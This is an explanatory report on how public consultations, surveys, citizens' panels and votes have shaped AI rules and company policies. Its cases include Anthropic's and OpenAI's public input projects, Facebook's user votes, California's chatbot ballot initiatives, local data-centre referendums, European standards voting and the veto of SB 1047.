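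This is fairly good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model. However, the researchers report only one model of each kind, so some differences might be due to chance in training. They also used the same training prompts for both, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some public principles had little to do with those prompts. None of the main tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such training, reported that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows a specific principle.

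The experiment is weaker evidence of what consultation adds to an expert draft, because the public's text replaced Anthropic's. In most consultations, officials revise a draft of their own. A closer test would be to give public comments to one team of drafters, withhold them from another, and compare the two revisions.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said that it had added to its own constitution a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. By the standards used for government policies, this is strong evidence of responsiveness, because the earlier text had nothing specific on accessibility, the public had asked for it, and Anthropic named the source of the change. However, it concerns a single principle that few people would oppose.

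### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that OpenAI used to look for places to change its own text, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts with four possible answers to each, ranked the answers and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask participants to comment on the Model Spec itself, which is long.

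To turn these rankings into proposals, OpenAI first had a reasoning model read the Model Spec and rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. Where the model and the participants disagreed, OpenAI looked for a change to the rules that would reduce the disagreement. In one version, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved the match. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

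OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policies, products in development and practical limits. It said it would be less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how often participants agreed with one another or how often they would have agreed with the model by chance. OpenAI also warns that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had learned about people rather than what the Model Spec says.

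Two secondary sources, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same outcomes for three proposals.

| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Their answers led to a proposal for clearer wording | Adopted, making clear that the permission covers any politician, party or topic |
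| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted to allow it | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI adopted the proposal that clarified an existing permission and refused or deferred those that would have loosened its restrictions. Its reasons for caution were sensible. Participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received personalised propaganda, so a survey showing that people like an answer does not establish that a rule allowing such answers would be safe.

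Even if OpenAI had accepted the proposal on erotica, that would have been weak evidence of the survey's influence, because the company had said before the survey it was exploring how to allow such material for adults. Under the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models were still not supposed to produce it in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's rules on self-harm did change in a way close to what the researcher had inferred from participants' survey answers. In the April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI instructed models to be supportive and not to encourage self-harm. By October, it had extended the same approach to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, with an example in which a user who has lost their job asks where to buy a rope.

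But OpenAI would probably have rewritten this section even without the survey. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and it was working with clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The survey may still have influenced the wording.

OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether its proposals reflected what they meant. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up in *CoVal* by publishing the criteria that participants had rated or written for judging answers to each prompt, about 15,000 in all. They tested the criteria by asking 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The criteria therefore captured something about people's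 preferences, but the test did not cover the changes to the Model Spec.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had to decide how to handle disagreement among participants. Hitzig and colleagues released one dataset with all the usable criteria and another with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context explained. The shorter dataset includes neither request, so a drafter who read only that version would not know that participants had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter dataset often reflects the dominant views among participants.

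### Model behaviour and safety thresholds

The Anthropic and OpenAI projects concerned how a chatbot should answer, not when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction between the Model Spec and the company's Preparedness Framework.

The difference limits how much these experiments can teach us about consulting the public on safety frameworks. Anyone can read two answers about a political dispute and choose the better one, but few people could compare two tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and judge which would identify more of the dangerous models. A mistake about tone is also easy to notice and reverse, while a threshold set too high may look fine until something goes badly wrong.

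The public can still help to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 about what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. In their top three choices, 47% included legal liability for AI companies, 44% included putting safety before growth, and only 27% included slowing AI development for safety. A drafter therefore can't infer from general support for safety how long people would wait for a model.

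In the same survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. A company that runs its own consultation and decides alone what to do with the answers is unlikely to overcome this distrust. Anthropic called its existing policy proposals "relevant" to the findings but did not report changing any rule in response.

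### Meta's Community Forums

Meta organises Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called "deliberative polling". Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. A comparison group answers the questions without deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of outside news.

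The first forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The 2023 forum was on generative AI, and 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part online. They discussed what chatbots should be allowed to do, such as act like humans or use a person's earlier conversations.

Majorities in all four countries were willing to allow both, as long as users knew. Most participants also thought AI had had a positive impact, and the share who thought so rose after deliberation. Because Meta paid for the event, critics could suspect that the briefing material made people friendlier to AI. Stanford's involvement and the use of outside advisers reduce this risk, but Meta still chose the subject. People who spend hours discussing how a chatbot should behave might also come to assume that companies should be building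 one.

In 2024, Meta held another forum, which asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Meta again asked about personalisation and how agents should deal with people, but not about tests for dangerous capabilities.

Stanford can use the comparison group to measure how deliberation changes participants, but not how the forums affected Meta, because there is no comparable company that held no forum. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it did not promise to follow them, unlike in the user votes that Facebook held until 2012. By IAP2's definitions, the forums are a thorough form of "consult" or perhaps "involve", even though participants did far more work than people who answer a call for comment.

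### Citizens' panels called by public bodies

Governments use smaller panels, which cost much more per participant but give people time to learn about a subject. When Belgium held the EU Council presidency in 2024, its government convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends between February and April. They heard from experts, discussed the role the EU should play in AI, and produced nine key messages for politicians.

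The Belgian panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The panel might still have influenced how the EU applied the Act and what policies followed, but this is hard to trace because its messages about subjects such as trust and education were broad, and the EU was already working on most of these subjects.

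An earlier British exercise was narrower in scope and better timed. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, held two citizens' juries while they were still preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. The juries, of 18 people each, met in Coventry and Manchester. They spent several days hearing evidence and considering cases in which a more accurate system explained its decisions less well.

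The jurors tended to put accuracy first for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but cared more about receiving an explanation in recruitment and criminal justice, partly because people might want to challenge the decision or do better next time. Under the final guidance, published in 2020, organisations should consider the setting and the effect on the person when deciding what to explain.

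The ICO's juries are better evidence of influence than Belgium's nine messages, because the jurors answered a specific question before the guidance was final and the ICO reported as a main finding that context matters. But the ICO also held discussions with industry, and a competent drafter might have reached the same conclusion without consulting anyone. The juries' more distinctive contribution was to show that ordinary people would accept less explanation in exchange for greater accuracy in medicine. A regulator might otherwise have assumed that the public always wants more transparency.

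The ICO's question suited a jury because it was mainly a choice between two things people value. A panel on AI safety could consider a similar choice, such as how much delay to accept in exchange for more testing. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular test works.

### Does being consulted make people accept a decision?

Psychologists have tested for decades whether a fair process makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students received a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target rated it fairer than those who could not speak did.

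The second result suggests that an organiser can gain some acceptance by listening politely to comments it has no intention of using. If so, participants' satisfaction is not a reliable sign of a good consultation. Their comments would not have improved the text, and a safety rule that failed to catch a dangerous model would still be inadequate, even if everyone thought the process was fair.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on how people respond to public decisions and concluded that fair procedures help, but far less than getting the outcome people want. A developer facing an expensive new testing duty will probably care more about the expense than about how well the regulator listened.

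Most people affected by a framework will never take part in a consultation about it, so their reaction to the process matters too. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) studied such reactions in a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, a citizens' panel tended to raise political support when the government adopted all the panel's recommendations, and lowered it when the government adopted none.

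This finding matters for AI because panels often produce broad lists of recommendations that no government will adopt in full. A government could reduce the danger by saying in advance which decisions are open and by explaining any refusals. It could also consult panels only on matters where it is ready to follow their advice, but it would learn very little if it convened them only when it expected to agree.

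These experiments did not concern AI safety frameworks. The closest evidence comes from people affected by a particular algorithm. In a laboratory study by Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not by itself make people think the result was fairer, but letting the group adjust the division did. A call for comment does not give participants that kind of control over the outcome.

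In the WeBuildAI project, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a charity that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped build a model of their own priorities, and these models voted on where each donation should go. Participants thought the process was fairer than before, and the researchers found that the resulting algorithm distributed food better. Measuring both outcomes is unusual, and it is useful because either could have improved without the other.

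WeBuildAI was a case study of one charity, not a randomised trial. Its participants also knew the work well and could see who got the food. People consulted on a safety framework rarely see its results, because success means an accident doesn't happen. It may therefore be harder to win their lasting trust and for them to notice if the final rule is bad.

### Group statements written by AI

Large groups can't hold a single conversation, and a human summariser may favour some members' views. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on an AI mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of public discussion.

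Participants in small groups wrote their views on a question, usually about British public policy. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose one statement. Members then criticised it, the system used their criticisms to write new versions, and the group picked a final one.

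The researchers compared the AI's statements with those written by human participants acting as mediators. Group members preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views had moved closer together after the process. The revised statements reflected criticism from those in the minority as well as the majority view. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

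The human mediators were not professionals, so an experienced facilitator might have done better than the AI. More importantly, the results measure agreement and how people judge a statement, not whether it is correct. The system did not check facts, so if everyone in a group misunderstood what a safety test measures, it could write a clear and popular statement based on that mistake. Experts would need to review such a statement before anyone put it into a framework.

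In 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to summarise a Polis consultation on the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, eight times as many as in Collective Constitutional AI, and the consultation produced far more text than a small team could easily read.

In another approach, called generative social choice, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to produce a short list of statements, chosen so that every sizeable group of participants had one that represented it. They tried this with Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. For someone drafting a safety framework, such a list may be more useful than a single statement that everyone can accept, because it keeps the disagreements that Anthropic's scoring method removed and shows roughly how many people hold each view.

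## Votes on AI rules and on company policies

A body that puts its text to a binding vote gives up the final decision. None of the organisers of panels or surveys did this. No electorate appears to have voted on an AI safety framework, and no AI developer appears to have let its users vote on its own framework. The nearest cases are Facebook's votes on its site policies, several Californian initiatives that never reached the ballot, dozens of local votes on data centres, and the votes of national standards bodies on European AI standards.

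### Facebook's user votes

In 2009, after an outcry over new terms of service, Facebook gave its users a formal say in changes to its site policies. It would publish each proposed change for comment. If more than 7,000 users commented, it had to hold a vote, and the result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active registered users took part.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | What most voters wanted | What Facebook did |
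|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | The new policies | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | The old policies (87%) | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | 300 million | The old policies (88%) | Adopted the new ones |

Facebook's last vote was on policy changes that included abolishing such votes. *Our Site Governance Vote*, by company vice president Schrage, reported that 589,141 people voted to keep the old policies. Turnout would have had to be about 450 times as high for the result to bind Facebook, which adopted the changes the day after the vote closed.

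In the agenda-setter model, voters who reject a proposal get the fallback policy. Under Facebook's rule, they got it only if turnout reached a threshold, and otherwise the company could do what it liked. Voters rejected Facebook's proposal by more than seven to one, but turnout was too low to bind the company.

A turnout threshold can give supporters of a change a reason not to vote. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 290 oppose a change and 20 support it. If all 310 vote, turnout is 31% and the change fails. If the 20 supporters abstain, turnout falls to 29% and the company can go ahead. A threshold that counted only the votes against, say 15% of all users, would remove this incentive. Such a threshold would not have blocked Facebook's changes in 2012, because only 0.06% of users voted against them.

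As Facebook grew from 200 million users to a billion, votes also became easier to call and much harder for users to win, because the trigger was a fixed 7,000 comments while the threshold was a percentage of users. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, published when the June 2012 vote opened, Schrage had already announced a review of whether the process still suited a company of that size.

Facebook had a reasonable case for not letting so few people decide for a billion. The voters had selected themselves, and the company said it had told users about the December vote by email and in their news feeds. It also argued that regulators now held it to account, including the US Federal Trade Commission, which required regular privacy audits. But if Facebook had really wanted to know what its users thought, it could have asked a random sample of a few thousand. Its promise to obey any vote that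 reached 30% turnout committed it to very little, since turnout in the first vote had been 0.3%.

The comments seem to have achieved more than the votes. Schrage said that the comment period in late 2012, along with talks with regulators, led to clearer wording on how Facebook would share data with its affiliates. He also said that Facebook had made dozens of substantive changes since 2009 in response to more than 150,000 comments. These are the company's claims, but even by its own account, no vote ever made it do something it did not want to do.

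### Two chatbot initiatives become one

California's ballot initiatives on chatbots and children began after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill covered companion chatbots, which imitate a human relationship. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have kept children from using any such chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or do certain other things. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, then pursued a ballot initiative on the issue.

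It filed its initiative on 22 October. The official summary, the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), lists risk assessments and risk labels, a ban on giving children AI products with an "unacceptable risk", a ban on smartphones in schools, and new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children.

OpenAI filed a rival ballot measure on 5 December. It would have required chatbots to tell minors that they were talking to an AI, and developers to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm. CalMatters, a Californian news site, reported that the measure largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, and that critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

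The critics' suspicion makes sense because of how California treats competing measures. Each text said that if both passed, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. If 55% of voters had approved the strict measure and 60% the mild one, only the mild one would have taken effect. A company can therefore defeat a strict initiative by proposing a more popular one, without persuading anyone to vote against the strict one.

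On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a merged text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described it as its own work and listed the main requirements:

- technology to tell children from adults, with protective settings for under-18s
- no advertising targeted at children, and no sale of their data without parental consent
- parental controls, and alerts to parents if a child shows signs of self-harm
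- safeguards against emotional dependence and simulated romance
- yearly risk assessments, and independent audits reported to the state attorney general

The last item resembles part of a safety framework, though only for risks to children. The merged text left out the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas Common Sense's first text had allowed penalties in lawsuits over actual harm.

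KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports each side's reason for the deal. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, said he would use any strategy that got protections for children into law.

### A statute, not a constitutional amendment

CalMatters reported that the merged measure would amend California's constitution and needed 874,641 signatures. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the existing chatbot law, objected to it partly because a constitutional rule is very hard to revise.

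The filing shows that this was a mistake. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends Chapter 22.6 of the Business and Professions Code, which is an ordinary statute, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office calls it a "proposed statutory initiative" in *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). It therefore needed 546,651 signatures, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The higher figure is the 8% required for a constitutional amendment.

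Padilla's worry was still partly right. California legislators need voters' approval to change a statute passed by initiative, unless the initiative says otherwise. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that this initiative let legislators make changes without another vote if two-thirds of the legislature and the governor agreed and the change was consistent with the act. Meeting those conditions is easier than amending the constitution but harder than passing an ordinary bill.

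The filing also suggests that OpenAI controlled the measure. The lawyers' cover letter, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Initiative 25-0036 Amdt. 1* (2026), submits the merged text as an amendment to initiative 25-0036. Common Sense's initiative was 25-0025, so the merged text apparently replaced OpenAI's. This fits a claim by Adam Billen of the non-profit Encode AI, an opponent of the measure, that only OpenAI could legally withdraw it or pay for signatures.

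### Objections from child-safety groups

Many groups that wanted stricter rules for chatbots opposed the merged measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two of them wrote to lawmakers soon after it appeared. In March more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. One of them, the privacy group EPIC (2026), said it would protect OpenAI rather than children.

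Their main complaint was about the measure's definition of harm. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that "severe harm" covered physical injury linked to suicide or violence but left out many effects on mental health. The groups also feared that the definition of encrypted user content would make it harder to obtain chat logs as evidence in court. The measure did address emotional dependence separately, but families could not have sued under it, so that protection would have depended heavily on how actively the attorney general enforced it.

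The groups also objected to the two-thirds rule because legislators might need to respond quickly to new dangers. Future changes would have had to meet standards such as supporting "economic progress", which a company could cite against almost any expensive new duty. The objection is fair for AI in particular, because the first rules on a new technology are the most likely to need correcting.

Common Sense negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the groups that had worked with it on earlier bills. John Bennett, who leads one of those groups, found the compromise puzzling because campaigners usually file a very strong initiative and then bargain it down in the legislature. Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

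### What the legislature did instead

OpenAI had paused the campaign by March 2026 but had not withdrawn the initiative, and its campaign committee still held $10 million. Billen called this a threat to collect the signatures and ask voters to override legislators if they did not do what OpenAI wanted. California makes such bargaining easier. For about a decade, proponents there have been able to withdraw an initiative before the election if they reach a compromise with the legislature (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025, *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*).

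The measure never went before voters. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, written by Padilla with Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. By May it had cleared two committees by votes of 7 to 0 and 13 to 0, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide.

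The law and the initiative share many provisions, including age checks, parental controls and limits on advertising to children, but they differ on some of the points the critics had raised.

| Subject | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claims | Enforcement by the attorney general, with no claims by families under the measure | Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harm |
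| Mental health | "Severe harm" limited to physical injury | Covers harm to users' mental health, including from flattery and manipulation |
| Time limits for minors | Not among the announced provisions | Required |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature, within set limits | An ordinary bill |

The entries for the law draw on *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) and *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026).

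OpenAI supported the final bill after negotiations that a source described to Forlini as occasionally heated. The company said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption. The talks gave companies the kind of direct access that critics of the EU Code complained about, but the final bill was stricter on liability and mental health than the text OpenAI had agreed to in January.

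The initiative may have weakened the law, as Billen feared. It may also have made legislators act sooner, since they risked losing control of the subject. But the secretary of state had until 25 June to determine which measures qualified for November, so by the time Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI could no longer threaten to put its text on that year's ballot. Raine's death and several lawsuits against OpenAI had also made chatbot safety urgent, and the unanimous committee votes suggest that a bill would probably have passed anyway.

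### The initiatives closest to AI safety

Three other Californian initiatives dealt in more detail with how the state would oversee AI developers, and all lapsed. One, from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose backers are anonymous, was obviously aimed at OpenAI. It would have created a state board with the power to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company, including conversions as far back as January 2024.

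The other two came from Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns. One would have set up a commission to check that AI companies kept their promises to serve the public. The second proposed an AI Safety Commission that could license AI companies, audit them, fine them and refuse to let them expand their systems' capabilities. It would also have required each company to have a plan for monitoring its AI and shutting it down. Of all the Californian proposals, the second of Oldham's came closest to letting voters decide on an oversight regime for advanced AI.

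Oldham withdrew both measures in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections, after it emerged that his stepsister worked for Anthropic. Oldham called the family connection a coincidence and said he had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them.

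The withdrawal is weak evidence of what voters would have thought of an AI Safety Commission. Oldham told Politico that he had never meant to run a serious campaign and only wanted people to see the idea. He would probably have struggled to collect over half a million signatures even if OpenAI had ignored him.

### How often initiatives succeed

Most initiatives submitted in California never reach the ballot. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 submitted since 1911, of which 401 (19%) qualified. Voters passed 35% of those, which is about 140 laws, or roughly one for every 15 initiatives submitted.

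By this standard, the failure of the AI initiatives is unsurprising. If each of the five filings had an independent 19% chance of qualifying, the probability that none would qualify is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. The actual chances were neither equal nor independent, because two of the filings merged and OpenAI could afford a campaign that Oldham could not. The historical rate also understates the prospects of a well-funded measure, because it includes many filings that nobody seriously tried to qualify.

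Klaus and colleagues also note that unsure voters tend to vote "no" and that many look for guidance to supporters and opponents they trust. That may be why OpenAI valued an alliance with Common Sense. Californians were split on the underlying issue. In a 2025 poll, 46% were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not. Steyer cited his own group's polling, which showed overwhelming support for stronger protections for children. The two polls asked different questions, and people can support a protection without worrying about their own family.

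### Local votes on data centres

Voters have decided many questions about where and on what terms companies may build data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. None of these votes was on a safety framework, because none decided which capabilities a developer must test for or when a model is too dangerous to release.

In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, a Wisconsin city with a large data centre project, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes the vote as the first of its kind in the country. The margin was larger in the Wisconsin village of Wrightstown, where voters opposed support for a large data centre by 1,033 to 151, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development*. That result did not bind the village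 board.

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 more local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results in favour of limits.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centres, such as the largest | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Add zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
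| Express opposition, without binding effect | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without binding effect | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land or otherwise clear the way for data centres | 6 | Defeated |
| Require reviews of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

A slightly different count by the firm Redbud Consulting found 45 measures, with Harwood again the only exception, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is overstated, because these were local votes and only a few imposed complete bans.

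Even Harwood did not clearly vote for data centres. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for any large development. *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da" centrelor de date AI* (Digi24) reports that the mayor told Business Insider the measure was not a referendum on data centres. It would not have affected the data centre already under construction, but a councillor feared that the developer might try to remove its site from the city, which would then lose the tax revenue.

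Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two votes for 1 December on bonds of up to $55 billion for a data centre campus, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled one for 15 December on whether to prohibit data centres. Clarksville's votes are unusual because they concern how to finance a particular project rather than whether to restrict projects in general.

### What the data centre votes mean

The New Republic reads the November results as a sign of how much Americans loathe Silicon Valley's data centre projects. A politician might go further and claim a mandate for tougher rules on AI itself. The margins were large, and voters ignored business groups' warnings about lost jobs and investment.

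But the reasons people gave were mostly local. In Ohio, which had more of these measures than any other state, residents told WVXU they were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Someone with these worries might object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter. The national polls have the same limitation. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 72% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, but this doesn't show whether they would oppose one elsewhere.

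A third reading is that residents mainly wanted more control over what companies built near them. Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with about 72% in favour, after residents sued the city to get the measure onto the ballot. In O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, one backer said that smaller data centres could still come and that the town needed "guardrails". Voters in Grove City, Ohio, required a vote on each large development instead of banning them all. In Harwood, the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and construction began within a month of residents learning about the project.

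The local explanations fit the evidence best, because most of the approved measures were not total bans and the stated complaints were about living near a data centre. Distrust of AI companies may have widened the margins of victory. The towns were not a random sample, since measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised. Olson's theory helps explain why they could organise. A data centre's neighbours are a small group with a lot at stake, unlike the people a capability test would protect.

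The votes could still influence AI development indirectly if restrictions spread and computing power becomes scarcer. For now that effect looks small. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned, and a developer that one town turns away can try another. A shortage of data centres would slow AI developers down but would not make them test their models more carefully.

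### How national bodies vote on European AI standards

The votes that come closest to deciding how companies must manage AI risks take place in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, where only the members, which are national standards organisations, can vote. Under the "national delegation principle" described in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each organisation gathers opinions from companies, campaigners and public authorities, usually through a national committee that follows the European committee's work, and then casts a single national vote.

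A draft normally goes through two votes. The first takes place during the public enquiry, when anyone can comment through their national organisation. This vote is weighted. Under CEN's rules, members can't attach conditions to their votes, such as the rewriting of a clause, and they must justify any "no" vote. The drafting committee therefore learns why members objected, whereas the proposer of a defeated initiative has to guess. After the committee has dealt with the comments, members hold a formal vote on the final draft.

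CEN counts votes twice on standards that the European Commission has requested, once for all members and once for a smaller group of "blue-type" members. A draft passes if the smaller group approves it, even if the members as a whole reject it. If the members as a whole approve it but the smaller group rejects it, the result stays pending. A national organisation outside the smaller group can therefore have much less influence over a standard for the AI Act than its membership suggests.

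CEN's *Formal Vote* gives three federations, ANEC (consumers), ECOS (environment) and ETUC (trade unions), the right to submit an opinion on the draft standard. They can argue that it protects people too little, but they can't vote against it.

The draft standard prEN 18286 covers quality management systems for AI, the internal procedures a company uses to meet its duties under the AI Act. It covers much more than the most powerful models and is not a safety framework, but a company that adopted it would have to organise its work around the standard. The draft entered public enquiry in autumn 2025, when the AI standards were running late. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC decided in October that, to speed up the standards, they could publish certain drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote.

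Skipping the formal vote saves time but makes the enquiry vote riskier for members. A member that votes "yes" and sends in technical comments may never get to vote on the resulting text. CEN warns members about this in its general guidance. A cautious member might therefore vote "no" on a draft it would have let through if it had expected a second vote.

The result of the enquiry on prEN 18286 does not appear to be public. After a formal vote, CEN sends the voting report and comments to its members, its partner organisations and the European Commission, among others, but does not list the public as a recipient. Anyone can look up the exact vote count on Harwood's development rules, but it is much harder to find out which countries supported a standard that companies across Europe may follow.

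## What followed when a framework was rejected or withdrawn

In theory, rejecting a proposal can leave the fallback worse or better than before. Four cases give some evidence on which happens. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, an AI bill lapsed in Canada's Parliament, Australia's government set aside its plan for mandatory AI rules, and Swiss voters rejected a law on electronic identity.

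| Proposal | Who stopped it, and why | Rules in the meantime | What replaced it | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, on the largest AI models | Governor, September 2024. Said it had the wrong scope and too little evidence behind it | Narrower state AI laws and companies' own frameworks | SB 53, a milder law | 12 months |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, January 2025 | Privacy law and a voluntary code | No general AI law | Still none promised after 17 months |
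| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Government, December 2025. Preferred to rely on existing laws | Existing laws and a voluntary standard | Guidance and an AI safety institute | No mandatory replacement |
| Switzerland's first electronic identity law | Voters, March 2021. Many did not want private companies to issue identities | Passports, identity cards and private logins | A state-run scheme, which voters approved in September 2025 | Four and a half years |

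### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the Senate in May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety framework, called a "safety and security protocol" in the bill, before training such a model, and to guard in it against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyber attack that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

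Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Meeting the first objection would broaden the law and meeting the second would narrow it, so the message gave Wiener little help with a second draft.

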